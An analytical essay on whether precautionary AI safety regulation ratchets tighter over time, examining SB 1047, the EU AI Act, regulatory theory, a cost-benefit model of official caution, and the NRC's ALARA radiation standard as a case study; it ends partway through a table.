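# The precautionary ratchet and mission creep in AI safety regulation

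## What the ratchet claim says and how to test it

Precautionary rules restrict an activity before anyone has proved it harmful. The precautionary ratchet is the claim that such rules are easily tightened but rarely loosened. Opponents of AI safety regulation use it to argue that the text of a first law matters less than the amendments, agency decisions and further laws that will follow.

Much of the argument concerns the EU AI Act, California's SB 1047 and the AI safety institutes. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI, sets duties for high-risk uses and adds separate duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. SB 1047 was a 2024 bill aimed at catastrophic harms from the most expensive models. The California legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced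 models and study their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first ones in 2023.

Supporters of such measures often say that safety rules help the industry. They argue that hospitals, banks and ordinary customers hold back from a technology they cannot judge for themselves. A credible safeguard, such as an outside test, a duty to report accidents or somebody to sue, gives them a reason to trust it without inspecting it. They then adopt it sooner, and developers recover the cost of the safeguard through a larger market. Article 1 of the EU AI Act reflects this argument by listing the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the law's purposes.

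Accelerationists, who want faster AI development with few legal restraints, argue that safeguards will not stay as limited as their supporters first proposed. They can accept that the proposed safeguards may be mild and may build trust, but they think it is a mistake to judge them only by the effects of the first draft.

The trust argument has a weak point that doesn't depend on a ratchet. In Pethokoukis and Howell's *Regulating AI* (2024), an interview, the regulation scholar Bronwyn Howell recalled the man who once had to walk with a flag in front of each motor car. She argued that pedestrians learned to watch the man instead of the car and were unprepared when he went away. But she also suggested that the internet may have escaped heavy regulation in the 1990s partly because people trusted a system that the security services had already proved in a controlled setting. If she is right,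 this supports the safety advocates, since early control would have helped bring about later freedom.

### Who makes the argument about AI

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, made the argument at length in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022). He argued that lawmakers must choose either permission or freedom as the default, and that if they choose permission, mandates pile up and officials almost never revisit the old ones. The investor Marc Andreessen, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), used the example of social media to argue that once a framework exists for suppressing content, even if only for the worst content, agencies and pressure groups will push to extend it. The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog *Marginal Revolution*, and the policy writer Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, warned that if a state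 creates regulators, they will look for things to regulate. Ball illustrated this with a hypothetical about the Frontier Model Division, an office that early drafts of SB 1047 would have created.

In his 2024 blog post *In Support of SB 1047*, Scott Aaronson stated the fear behind the ratchet claim more bluntly than most of the bill's opponents did. Aaronson, a quantum complexity theorist who had just finished two years' leave at OpenAI, thought the bill did "remarkably little". As he described the bill, a company that spent more than $100 million training a model would have to notify the government and submit a safety plan. Employees who raised safety concerns would get whistleblower protection. If a company failed to take reasonable precautions and its AI then caused a catastrophe, people could sue it, which he presumed they could do already.

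The only good explanation Aaronson could find for why so many technology leaders fought the bill was that they saw it as a stalking horse, a harmless-looking cover for a larger aim. On this view, they objected in principle to giving people worried about AI catastrophes a say, whatever the bill contained, because those people would then "take a mile rather than an inch" and kill the industry.

He replied that the same slippery-slope argument would rule out any AI regulation. Someone who opposes SB 1047 on this ground must therefore either deny that building entities with humanlike intelligence is risky or believe that government should never intervene in the market.

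The first half of that reply is correct, because if the contents of a bill are irrelevant, no redrafting could satisfy the critic. But the second half overlooks other positions a critic can hold. A critic can weigh future tightening against a bill's benefits, and might then accept a rule against a grave danger but reject one with small benefits. A critic might also believe that only some designs ratchet, for instance that a new agency with an open-ended mandate will expand while a narrow law with a sunset clause (a date on which it expires unless legislators renew it) will not. One of Aaronson's commenters objected only to regulating a technology that had not yet done significant harm.

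Another commenter, who favoured the bill, wrote that first efforts generally turn out badly and that California should pass this one so that the next version could build on it. Aaronson agreed that a better bill could always follow. An opponent could fairly read this as confirmation that supporters see the first law as a base for later ones, though improving a law does not have to mean tightening it.

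### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

Thierer criticises the precautionary principle, a name that covers rules of very different strength. Governments adopted a weak form in the Rio Declaration of 1992, and organisers of a conference at the Wingspread centre in Wisconsin produced a strong one in January 1998. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics programme at the University of Texas, sets out both wordings. Under the Rio text, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures, so a regulator may act without proof of harm. The Wingspread text goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, so a developer may not act without proof of safety.

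Critics usually define the precautionary principle in its strong form or an even stricter one. Thierer described it as holding innovations back until their creators can prove that they will cause no theoretical harm, but neither Rio nor Wingspread sets a standard of zero harm. SB 1047, as Aaronson described it, was much closer to the weak form, because it required notice and a plan but no official approval before a model's release. The accelerationist fear can be read as a prediction that laws which start in the weak form drift towards the strong one.

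The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Ethics Unwrapped quotes, calls the principle "hopelessly vague." He also calls it incoherent, because it creates a presumption in favor of regulating whenever harm threatens but ignores the harm that regulation can do, such as delaying a medicine. This is a serious objection to the strong form of the principle, but a weaker one to the Rio version, which already considers the costs of precaution by calling for "cost-effective" measures.

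Even Thierer accepted the most extreme precautionary controls for some harms, such as those that are highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic, and he gave autonomous weapons as an example. Catastrophic-risk bills, which mainly target mass-casualty or very costly harms, ostensibly fall within this exception. To oppose one on his terms, a critic has to show either that the catastrophe is too speculative or, using a ratchet argument, that the bill will not stay limited to catastrophic harms.

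### Where the idea comes from

Scholars of regulation described the pattern decades before anyone applied it to AI. Jerry Mashaw's 1979 essay *Regulation, Logic, and Ideology* traced it through American government. In Mashaw's account, legislators respond to a particular accident by defining a general problem, so that an unsafe model of car becomes the problem of motor vehicle safety. They know too little to solve the general problem, so they create an agency. The agency's staff do not want a repeat of the accident that led to its creation, and when in doubt they choose to regulate now. They also prefer general rules and licences because these are easier to enforce. Showing that a petrol station failed to post an octane rating is far easier than proving in a long hearing that the omission was unfair. Courts then tend to uphold the powers the agency claims, and each programme uncovers related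 problems that seem to need a programme too.

Mashaw concluded that the system tends on its own towards "increasingly stringent and pervasive regulation", but that this tendency was "not inexorable". It depended on a shared belief that government must be effective at getting things done, which he thought Americans were losing at the time.

The name comes from a chapter called "The Regulatory Ratchet" in Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan's *Going by the Book* (1982), a study of unreasonable enforcement in protective regulation. *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economic historian Robert Higgs, traces the growth of the American federal government through two world wars and the Great Depression. In his account, officials gain powers in an emergency and give up many of them afterwards, but, as Econlib summarises it, their powers never return to the earlier level. After the Second World War,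 for instance, officials quickly dismantled much of the apparatus of economic control but kept an expanded income tax and a large foreign-aid programme. Higgs also held that a crisis needs a receptive ideology to produce this growth. In the depression of 1893 to 1896, President Grover Cleveland refused federal relief for the unemployed and resisted an income tax, because both conflicted with his view of the Constitution.

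Economists objected that some crises left no lasting mark on public spending. Higgs replied, in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, that they had measured the wrong thing, because his claim was about the scope and power of government and the attitudes of the people who run it. His example was the generation of lawyers and academics who came out of wartime service with what one biographer called "a taste for power". It is reasonable to point out that spending data don't capture such changes, but this reply also makes the thesis harder to refute, since almost any repeal is compatible with a lingering change of attitude.

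The most absolute version is recent. Lee (2019), in *The Regulatory Ratchet*, compared regulation to a tool that applies force "in one and only one direction" and explained why repeal seldom happens. The people who bear a rule's costs are many and scattered, and most never trace the cost to the rule. The people who gain from it organise, as do the lawyers and suppliers who serve them. When the rule causes a new problem, more regulation is easier to sell than repeal. (Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, adds an account of officials' incentives, in which they take the blame for a wrong approval and hardly any for a wrong refusal.)

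Lee's leading example is less one-directional than his metaphor. American wage caps during the Second World War led employers to compete for workers by offering health insurance, and the government exempted most of that insurance from the workers' income tax. The tax exemption outlived the war and shaped the health care market for decades, but the wage and price controls, the more drastic restriction, ended. Lee also proposes that anyone doing a cost-benefit analysis of a new rule should include the likelihood that it will lead to further rules, and his example's limits don't undermine that proposal.

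### Three claims and their tests

The writers above make different claims, and each claim could be true while the others are false. Mashaw's phrase "stringent and pervasive" combines two of them. One is about stringency, which is how much a rule demands of those it already covers, and the other is about scope, which is the range of actors, products and harms it covers. Andreessen, Cowen and Ball worry mainly about scope, while Lee and Thierer also rely on a third claim, that reversal is rare.

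| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stringency rises | The same developer must do more for the same kind of model than when the law took effect, although nobody has found a new danger | Officials lighten the duties, or leave them alone for years |
| Scope widens | Legislators, officials or courts apply the law to harms or firms outside its original purpose | Attempts to extend the law fail, or legislators raise its thresholds and drop groups it used to cover |
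| Reversal is rare | Rules outlive the danger or the evidence behind them, and attempts at repeal fail | Legislators repeal rules or let them lapse, and restriction returns to its earlier level or below |

Thierer cited a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that 68 percent of American federal regulations had never been updated and another 17 percent had been updated only once. This supports the claim that officials seldom reverse rules, but it weakens the claim that rules tighten, because a rule that has never been amended has not become stricter on paper. It might still have become stricter in practice. The nuclear standard ALARA, which requires operators to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", can tighten without any amendment when officials change their view of what is reasonable. A test of stringency therefore has to look at enforcement as well as text.

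A law's scope can also grow without any official deciding to expand it. For example, a law that covers every model costing more than $100 million to train will cover more models each year if training budgets rise. This growth should be counted separately from scope creep, which is the spread of a law beyond the harms or actors it was passed for. Mashaw's examples are closer to scope creep. Regulators took on trucks because they already regulated railways, then airlines because they regulated trucks. The Federal Communications Commission extended its reach to cable television, even though cable had solved, for many viewers, the shortage of broadcast frequencies that originally justified regulation. But Congress voted to deregulate airline fares and routes in 1978, the year before his essay appeared.

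Whether a reversal counts against the ratchet claim depends on the baseline. Any substantial repeal is a counterexample to Lee's version. Higgs expects a partial retreat after a crisis, so only a return to the level before the crisis would be a counterexample to his. The period matters too. American presidents rarely tried to repeal their predecessors' regulatory actions before 2017, according to a City Journal review of John D. Graham's *Regulatory Reform from Nixon to Biden*. Since then Graham finds "ping ponging", as when the first Trump administration reversed Obama's rules on power plant and tailpipe emissions and Biden reinstated them. A claim drawn from the decades before 2017 may not describe the system in which legislators are now writing AI rules.

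### Why growth alone does not show a ratchet

Critics often point to the volume of regulation. The Mercatus Center put the American Code of Federal Regulations at over 170,000 pages in 2012, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Pitching Retrospective Review as a Cure for Regulatory Accumulation* observes that agencies add thousands of rules a year and seldom remove old ones. But Michael Mandel and Diana Carew, the economists whom Mercatus quotes on the causes of this build-up, begin their list of triggers with new technologies. A country with more chemicals, aircraft and software than it had in 1950 would have more rules even if its officials responded perfectly to risk.

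Suppose we could score, out of ten, how much restriction a technology's known danger justifies, and the scores over four periods were 2, 5, 9 and 2. A responsive regulator would set the rules at those levels. A regulator in a complete ratchet never goes below the highest level it has reached, so it would set them at 2, 5, 9 and 9. Higgs would expect the last figure to be somewhere in between, such as 5. All three patterns are the same for the first three periods, because they differ only when the danger shrinks or the evidence for it collapses.

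The other informative case is a danger that stays constant. If the justified level stays at 5 while the rules rise to 6 and then 7, something other than risk is driving them, as Mashaw's account of agencies and courts would predict. But rules that tighten while the danger stays constant are not necessarily too strict. If the first law was too weak, tightening brings it closer to the right level, and Mashaw himself called the question of how much regulation is enough "outrageously complicated".

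AI has offered few clear tests of the ratchet claim. Models have grown more capable every year since legislators began drafting these laws, so stricter rules are equally consistent with a ratchet and with a sensible response to those capabilities. If a new government scraps its predecessor's AI policy for political reasons, that counts against the claim that reversal is rare, but it reveals little about whether officials relax rules when a danger turns out to be smaller than they feared.

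Emergencies are better tests of the ratchet claim because they end. *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste and the Ratcheting Effect*, a study of the COVID-19 pandemic, defines the effect as crisis policies remaining in place well after the crisis is over. It introduces annual counts of regulatory restrictions in each American state from 2018 to 2020. These counts can show restrictions rising as the pandemic arrived, but showing a ratchet would also require counts from the years after it ended.

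## Why officials may err towards caution

Counts of restrictions can show that rules outlasted a danger, but not why officials kept them. The usual explanation is that they fear blame. If an official approves a drug that later injures people, reporters can interview the victims and investigators can find her signature on the approval. If she instead refuses a drug that would have saved lives, some patients die of a disease they already had, and their families never learn that the drug would have helped.

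Jason Crawford gave the clearest statement of this argument in Roots of Progress' *Who regulates the regulators?* (2023). He didn't think that regulators were bad people. He thought they faced three one-sided incentives: the public blames them for anything that goes wrong, doesn't blame them for slowing progress, and gives them no credit when something they approved turns out well. (One former American drug regulator recalled a supervisor who held back a new insulin because a fast approval would look bad if anything went wrong.)

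Crawford saw the same caution inside large companies. He quoted a founder whose startup Google had bought, who complained that a minor change to a minor Google product needed more than fifteen approvals. But a company that becomes too cautious can lose customers to a competitor, while anyone who wants to build a nuclear plant in the United States has to satisfy the one national regulator or build abroad.

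He also named some apparent exceptions. Building codes, restaurant inspections and driving licences seem to have made people safer without crippling the activities they govern. Restaurant inspectors can also be blamed when a diner is poisoned, so blame alone can't be enough to produce excessive caution. Inspectors may avoid excessive caution because the owner of a wrongly closed restaurant is an obvious victim and will complain loudly. An AI developer whose model was blocked would be just as obvious a victim, and a much richer one, although nobody could identify most of the users who would have benefited.

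### The two-error rule

A small model makes the bias easier to see. Suppose a product has a probability p of being harmful. If it is harmful, approving it causes harm H. If it is harmless, approving it brings benefit B. Refusing it causes no harm and brings no benefit. Approval is then worth (1 − p)B − pH on average, so society should approve when

p < B / (B + H)

Now suppose the official counts harm in full but counts forgone benefits at only a fraction k of their value. She approves when

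p < kB / (kB + H)

If B and H are both 100, society's cutoff is 0.50. If k is 0.2, the official's cutoff is 20/120, or about 0.17. A product with a 30 percent chance of being harmful has an expected benefit of 70 and an expected harm of 30, so society would gain 40 by approving it. The official refuses because she counts the benefit as only 14, which is less than the expected harm.

A low cutoff is not evidence of bias, though. If B is 100 and H is 9,900, society's cutoff is 1 percent, so even an official who counts benefits in full should refuse a product with a 2 percent chance of being harmful. People who disagree about catastrophic-risk bills may disagree only about p and H, in which case officials' incentives are irrelevant to their disagreement.

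The model also assumes that the official counts the harm in full. She may discount a harm that is slow and hard to trace, as many deaths from air pollution are. If she discounts harms and benefits equally, her cutoff returns to 0.50. We should therefore expect the most excess caution about sudden harms with a clear cause, such as an AI-assisted attack on a hospital, and less about gradual ones, such as a loss of skills among people who rely on AI.

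Finally, the rule applies to gatekeepers, which many AI proposals don't create. Under SB 1047, for example, no official could have wrongly refused a model. Officials could still have demanded too much when enforcing the law, but excessive paperwork usually does much less harm than losing the whole benefit of a model.

### Why steady caution is not a ratchet

If k stays at 0.2, the official's cutoff stays at 0.17. When better evidence lowers a product's probability of harm from 0.30 to 0.10, she approves it, though later than she should have. Biased incentives alone therefore predict rules that are too strict by a steady margin, but they don't explain a ratchet.

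One candidate is a special penalty for repeal. Crawford argued that rules are hard to undo because undoing them "looks like not caring about safety". In the model, the official therefore gives benefits even less weight when lifting an old restriction than when imposing a new one. Suppose k is 0.2 for a new restriction and 0.05 for lifting an old one. Her cutoff for lifting the old one is then 5/105, or about 0.05. At a probability of harm of 0.10, she would approve a new product but keep an existing ban on an identical one. This is a real ratchet, because whether a product is restricted depends on its history as well as its danger.

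Another possible cause is the cycle of accidents that Crawford described. A disaster leads to a review process, a second disaster happens despite it, and people conclude that the process was too lax. Officials add requirements each time but never review the old ones. The table compares two hypothetical agencies that start with 20 requirements and add 10 after each accident. One never reviews its requirements, and the other removes a third of the total after each addition.

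| Point in the sequence | Requirements without review | Requirements with review |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 |
| After the first accident | 30 | 20 |
| After the second | 40 | 20 |
| After the third | 50 | 20 |
| After the fourth | 60 | 20 |

Both agencies have the same accidents and react in the same way. If the first agency began reviewing only after it had reached 60 requirements, it would have about 47 after the next accident and about 38 after the one following. So a late review can still reverse much of the growth.

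The example leaves out several complications. A reviewer who has to remove a third of the requirements might remove useful ones. A review clause also does little if reviewers have the same incentives as the officials who wrote the rules, because a reviewer who fears blame for every repeal might remove almost none. Rules that work also prevent some of the accidents that would have led to more rules, so this kind of ratchet should add rules fastest where the existing ones are failing.

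Rules can also create groups with an interest in defending them, as Lee argued. Compliance staff and the full-time administrators hired to run research hospitals' ethics boards owe their jobs to rules. A firm that has already paid to comply may want to keep a requirement that would be expensive for a new competitor. Even if officials are unbiased, these interests could preserve a rule long after people have forgotten the accident that prompted it.

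### How one law can lead to another

Opponents of AI bills worry that an agency will tighten its own rules, and also that a first law will make a second one easier to pass. The law professor Eugene Volokh explained how this second process can happen in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He defined a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision you might like materially raises the chance that other people will later make a decision you oppose. Pointing to a clear line between the two laws therefore doesn't answer the worry, because other people will choose where to draw it.

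A first law can lower the cost of the next. Volokh imagined a vote on street cameras. Twenty percent of the voters oppose any cameras, 20 percent want cameras without face recognition, and 60 percent want cameras with it. But 30 percent of each of the last two groups think that cameras cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition therefore gets 42 percent of the vote and fails, while a proposal for plain cameras gets 56 percent and passes. Once the government has paid for the cameras, the cost objection disappears and face recognition passes with 60 percent, so the voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped to bring about the result they most opposed.

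This mechanism seems to me the most likely to apply to AI law. Some scholars have proposed that governments keep a register of the most advanced models. A government with a register knows who the developers are and has staff who have learned to read their documents, so it could license those developers more cheaply than a government starting from nothing. But the savings matter only if enough people want licensing.

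A law can also change attitudes. Someone who knows little about peyote may reasonably infer from its illegality that it is dangerous, because legislators presumably consulted experts. Volokh expected this effect to be stronger for complex subjects and for voters without firm opinions, though he called these conjectures unproven. AI is complex, and many voters have no firm opinions about it. The effect on later laws would depend largely on the reason voters remembered for the first one. They might take SB 1047 to mean that government may act against mass-casualty risks, or that it may supervise AI models in general, and the second reading would justify many more laws. Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, similarly stressed that actions in law and public policy usually need a justification, which can outlast the case it was first used for.

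Small steps may escape notice. Most people have no opinion on a ban on one rare type of rifle, and journalists would rather cover a new policy than another extension of an old one. A lower training-cost threshold or a longer reporting form could pass unnoticed too. But the largest AI companies employ people to watch for such changes, so the danger is greater for small developers and academic groups.

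A first law can shift political power too. In another of Volokh's examples, half of voters own guns, and a handgun ban has the support of 20 percent of owners and 75 percent of non-owners, or 47.5 percent of all voters. If costly training requirements reduce gun owners to 40 percent of voters, support rises to 53 percent even though nobody has changed their mind. A new agency has a similar effect because its employees have a stake in its growth. An AI law could create a constituency of officials and outside auditors, which is close to what Cowen and Ball feared.

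But power can also shift towards opponents of restriction. Volokh suggested that if Congress legalised marijuana sales but banned advertising, the new industry would grow and use its money to lobby against the ban. Similarly, a mild AI law that left developers free to expand could leave them with more money to lobby against it.

Volokh also described political momentum, in which a victory makes a movement look strong and legislators become less willing to oppose its next proposal. He thought it could therefore be rational to oppose even a modest bill when its backers openly want a much broader one. An opponent of SB 1047 could have agreed with Aaronson that the bill did very little and still have feared that passing it would make its supporters' next proposal harder to oppose.

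This caution can deprive society of a good law if enough people who like a modest law vote against it because they fear the next one. Volokh noted that blocking the first step may also provoke a backlash that brings about the feared result. An AI developer who defeats a mild bill may face a harsher one after an accident. Volokh also admitted that his analysis "cries out for empirical research". Gun confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but he said it was impossible to be sure that registration had helped cause it.

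### What pushes the other way

Officials also face pressure to be less cautious, most obviously from industry lobbying. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) describes how, in 2013, a European industry group began to promote an "innovation principle", under which EU institutions should assess how each proposed rule would affect innovation. Some critics saw this as an attempt to neutralise the precautionary principle, but the European Commission adopted the innovation principle in its procedures for evaluating AI, and Kaivanto says that it guided the development of the EU AI Act. Companies don't always lobby for looser rules, however, since an established firm may gain from a rule that keeps competitors out.

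Budgets also limit officials. An agency with a fixed staff can't check an endless list of requirements, so some will go unenforced. But where a product needs approval, a staff shortage makes regulation more restrictive, because it delays the approval.

Courts can strike down rules that go too far. Volokh argued that firm constitutional limits can make modest regulation easier to pass, because people who fear an extreme law can support a mild one once courts have ruled out the extreme one. But litigation can also increase the demands on agencies. In American environmental review, each case an agency lost set a higher standard for the next report.

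The last pressure is blame for lost growth, which directly raises k. Kaivanto observes that policymakers in most countries now recognise how much productivity depends on innovation. If voters and ministers begin to punish officials for missed opportunities, and k rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the cutoff in the earlier example rises from 0.17 to 0.44. If officials fear a reputation for killing an industry more than they fear an accident, k could reach 2. The cutoff would then be 0.67, and they would approve products that society should refuse. The direction of the bias therefore depends on whom the public blames, which can change within a few years.

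### Counting both errors

Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of the precautionary and innovation principles are compatible because both require officials to consider the losses from wrong approvals and wrong refusals. The Rio text already includes a "cost-effective" condition, and the weak innovation principle requires a full account of what a restriction would give up but doesn't require officials to always favour innovation. The strong forms conflict because each gives absolute priority to avoiding a different kind of loss.

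His model uses the ratio of the expected loss from a wrong refusal to the expected loss from a wrong approval. If the ratio is low enough, the regulator should restrict the product at once, and if it is high enough, she should allow it at once. In between, she should wait and monitor. When there is no scientific way to tell harmful products from harmless ones, there is no middle range, and she should restrict below a ratio of 1 and allow above it. With losses of B and H, this is the same as the two-error rule. For the product with a 30 percent chance of harm, the ratio is 70 to 30, so the regulator should allow it. An official with k at 0.2 sees a ratio of 14 to 30 and restricts it.

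Kaivanto insists that regulators must do this calculation for a specific measure rather than for "precaution" in general, since a ban and a reporting duty give up very different benefits. They also have to include any harm the measure itself causes. For instance, when countries phased out refrigerants that were damaging the ozone layer, some of the substitutes proved toxic to laboratory animals, and their higher price could slow the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries.

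None of this removes the official's bias. The model assumes unbiased cost estimates, but Kaivanto concedes that interest groups will fight over the figures. The difficulty is greatest for general-purpose AI models, whose possible uses he thinks are too open-ended for anyone to list all the relevant costs. An official who wanted to avoid blame could follow the rule exactly and still refuse too much by choosing a low estimate of B.

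## How the ALARA radiation standard works and tightens

ALARA requires nuclear plants to keep radiation doses as low as is "reasonably achievable". To decide what is reasonable, American nuclear regulators have had a written rule for weighing costs against benefits since 1975, when they put a dollar value on avoided radiation. Critics say plants ended up doing far more than was reasonable. In July 2026 regulators largely accepted that criticism and proposed to drop the term.

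### The model, the limits and the duty

Radiation protection begins with the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is safe. The American unit of dose is the rem, and people in the United States receive about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources. LNT lets regulators add doses together across a population. If 10,000 people receive 1 rem each, their collective dose is 10,000 person-rem, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates would cause 5.8 cancer deaths. The model predicts the same number of deaths if a million people receive 0.01 rem each.

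Researchers can't check the second prediction by counting deaths. In its 2026 proposal, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, described cancer risk among atomic bomb survivors as proportional to dose down to about 10 rem. Below that, it said, any effect is too small to distinguish from the normal cancer death rate, because about 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers anyway. When the NRC adopted its present standards in 1991, it conceded that nobody had firmly established a risk at very low doses and chose LNT as a matter of policy.

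The law then limits the dose from licensed activities to 5 rem a year for a radiation worker and 0.1 rem a year for a member of the public. The NRC set the worker limit so that the risk of a fatal cancer would roughly match the risk of death in industries without radiation. Under LNT, someone who received the full public limit every year for 70 years would add about 0.35 percentage points to that 20 percent risk of dying from cancer.

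If LNT is right, a plant that obeys the limits still causes some harm. ALARA therefore requires it to reduce doses further where it reasonably can. The idea goes back to 1959, when the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists, recommended keeping doses "as low as practicable". The ICRP later replaced "practicable" with "reasonably achievable" to stress that the effort should be reasonable. The change may have mattered little in American law, since the NRC's rules for uranium mills treat the two terms as equivalent.

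In 1975 the NRC wrote the duty into Appendix I to 10 CFR Part 50, which covers the radioactive gases and liquids that reactors release in normal operation. The NRC's definition of "reasonably achievable" takes into account the state of technology and the cost of an improvement relative to its benefits to public health. A filter that is too expensive in one decade may be cheap in the next, and the plant must then install it even though the text of the rule has not changed. A duty to take "reasonable" precautions against an AI catastrophe could tighten in the same way.

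### Devanney's charge

Jack Devanney, an engineer who wrote *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), goes further and argues that "reasonable" came to mean "affordable", so new requirements absorb any saving and nuclear power can never undercut its rivals.

Suppose gas plants produce electricity for $60 per megawatt-hour and a nuclear company finds a way to do it for $45. According to Devanney, regulators notice that the company can afford another $15 of safety measures and ask for them. The price of nuclear power goes back to $60, and the company has no reason to look for the next saving. If gas then becomes more expensive, nuclear power can too.

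If the test instead compares a measure's cost with its health benefit, a filter that costs $4,000 for each person-rem it avoids is equally good value whether the plant is highly profitable or about to close, so the $15 saving is irrelevant. Whether Devanney is right about the law therefore depends on which test regulators wrote.

### The price of a person-rem

The cost-benefit test in Appendix I requires an applicant to list every item of "reasonably demonstrated technology" that would reduce the radiation dose to people living within 50 miles of the reactor. The applicant adds the items in order of value, best first, and stops when the next one would cost more than its dose reduction is worth. The test applies in addition to numerical goals, such as a maximum of 0.015 rem a year to any organ from radioactive iodine and particles.

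The test requires a price per person-rem, and the NRC recounted the history of that price in its 2022 reassessment. The studies on record at hearings in 1974 gave values from $10 to $980. The commissioners found no consensus and adopted $1,000 "as an interim measure", slightly above the highest figure they had. In 1995, the NRC calculated a price by multiplying the value of a statistical life (what society will pay to prevent one death on average) by the risk of death from one person-rem. A value of $3 million and a risk of 7.3 in 10,000 gave $2,190, which the NRC rounded to $2,000. In 2022, it used $9 million and a risk of 5.8 in 10,000 and arrived at $5,200, in 2014 dollars.

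The estimated risk fell between those two calculations, so the price rose only because officials placed a higher value on preventing a death.

For example, a $200,000 filter that would avoid 50 person-rem over its lifetime costs $4,000 per person-rem avoided. A second filter at the same price would catch some of what the first missed and avoid another 20 person-rem, at $10,000 per person-rem.

| Value of a person-rem | First filter (avoids 50) | Second filter (avoids 20) |
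|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (1975) | Worth $50,000, so it fails | Worth $20,000, so it fails |
| $2,000 (1995) | Worth $100,000, so it fails | Worth $40,000, so it fails |
| $5,200 (2022) | Worth $260,000, so it passes | Worth $104,000, so it fails |

The first filter fails at the two older values and passes at the newest. By the EPA's risk figure, preventing one death would take about 34 such filters and cost $6.9 million, less than the $9 million officials now use. The second filter fails at every value, so the formula does have a stopping point.

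The table makes the test look as if it has tightened fivefold, but most of that is inflation. American consumer prices rose about 4.4 times between 1975 and 2014. If the first filter cost $200,000 in 2014, an equivalent one would have cost about $45,000 in 1975. That is about $900 per person-rem, so it would have passed in 1975 as well. (It would have failed in 1995, when it would have cost about $2,600 per person-rem.)

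The NRC never updated the regulation itself, either. The $5,200 figure is in guidance, while Appendix I, as CustomsMobile reproduced it in August 2026, still has the "interim" $1,000. According to another NRC document, an applicant may use a lower value if it can justify one. Inflation had removed about three-quarters of the value of that $1,000 by 2014, so the written test for reactor releases has become less demanding, which is the opposite of a ratchet.

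### Whether practice followed the formula

Plants often spent far more than the formula would justify. The NRC wrote in its 2026 proposal that companies differ widely in what they will pay to avoid a person-rem, and that their benchmarks generally "significantly exceed" the agency's official value. It said the test of reasonableness had gradually turned into an expectation that plants use any available means of reducing a dose, however small the benefit.

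This is partly because the formula in Appendix I has only ever applied to releases from reactors. For workers, the law required "every reasonable effort" to reduce doses and gave no price. The NRC (1995) did use $1,000 per person-rem as a reference point when it analysed workplace ALARA programmes, but a figure in an analysis gives a plant manager little protection from an inspector who thinks the manager could have done more.

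The NRC also blamed the threat of enforcement, which it thought encouraged plants to reduce doses by rote. Plant managers face incentives similar to those Crawford described for officials, because buying too much shielding wastes some money, while buying too little may lead to an enforcement action.

One unused exemption suggests how strong this caution was. In 1991 the NRC introduced "planned special exposures", which let a worker receive up to twice the annual limit in exceptional circumstances. This would be useful for occasional maintenance jobs at plants, but in 35 years no company reported using it, probably because of the paperwork and because the NRC had described it as a last resort. Instead, companies put up more shielding or hired extra workers to share the dose.

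Workers rarely receive even a small fraction of the dose limit. When the EPA studied air emissions from 412 licensed facilities, it found that most gave a nearby member of the public no more than 0.001 rem a year. These low doses don't prove that companies overspent, because cheap measures could have achieved much of the reduction.

The NRC's testimony should be read with some caution because the agency was carrying out a presidential order to reconsider ALARA. In 2021 it had told petitioners that the duty was reasonable as it stood, and that a plant complied if it took reasonable measures and did not have to reach an absolute minimum. In 2026 it said that this description was still correct but that companies and inspectors had not applied it properly.

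Even if we accept the NRC's account, it supports only part of Devanney's charge. It describes a drift from requiring what is "reasonable" to requiring what is "available", while Devanney's charge is that regulators require what is "affordable". A plant spends too much under either standard, but only an "affordable" standard would raise its requirements because it had found a way to save money. To show that regulators apply such a standard, Devanney would need cases in which they asked for more after a plant's costs fell, or asked for less from plants in financial trouble.

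The numerical limits hardly changed. The NRC introduced the public limit of 0.1 rem in 1991, with allowances for existing facilities that would struggle to meet it, but refused to follow the ICRP's recommendation to cut the worker limit to an average of 2 rem a year. NRC staff proposed moving closer to international recommendations in 2008. The commissioners rejected a lower worker limit in 2012, most people who commented in 2014 doubted that the remaining changes were worth their cost, and the NRC abandoned the project in 2016. Petitioners asked in 2015 for a worker limit of 10 rem and the end of ALARA, but the NRC turned them down in 2021. So any tightening after 1991 came mainly from how people applied the open-ended word "reasonably" in ALARA.

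### The order and the proposed rule

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to reconsider both LNT and ALARA and to consider "determinate" limits, meaning fixed doses below which a plant would have no further duty to reduce exposure. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order said LNT and ALARA "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results". The Energy Department, which has its own radiation rules, has since stopped using ALARA.

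The NRC published its proposal on 15 July 2026 and took comments until 31 August, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). The NRC accepted the order's criticism of ALARA but not of LNT. It found no scientific consensus on a safe threshold and no alternative model ready for use. It also cited a 2020 analysis that concluded any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, well below the worker limit. For that reason, it declined to base the whole system on determinate limits.

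| | Current rules | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model of low-dose risk | LNT | Still linear, with less emphasis on the lack of a threshold |
| Worker limit | 5 rem a year, or 10 in exceptional circumstances | 5 rem a year, with an easier route to 10 |
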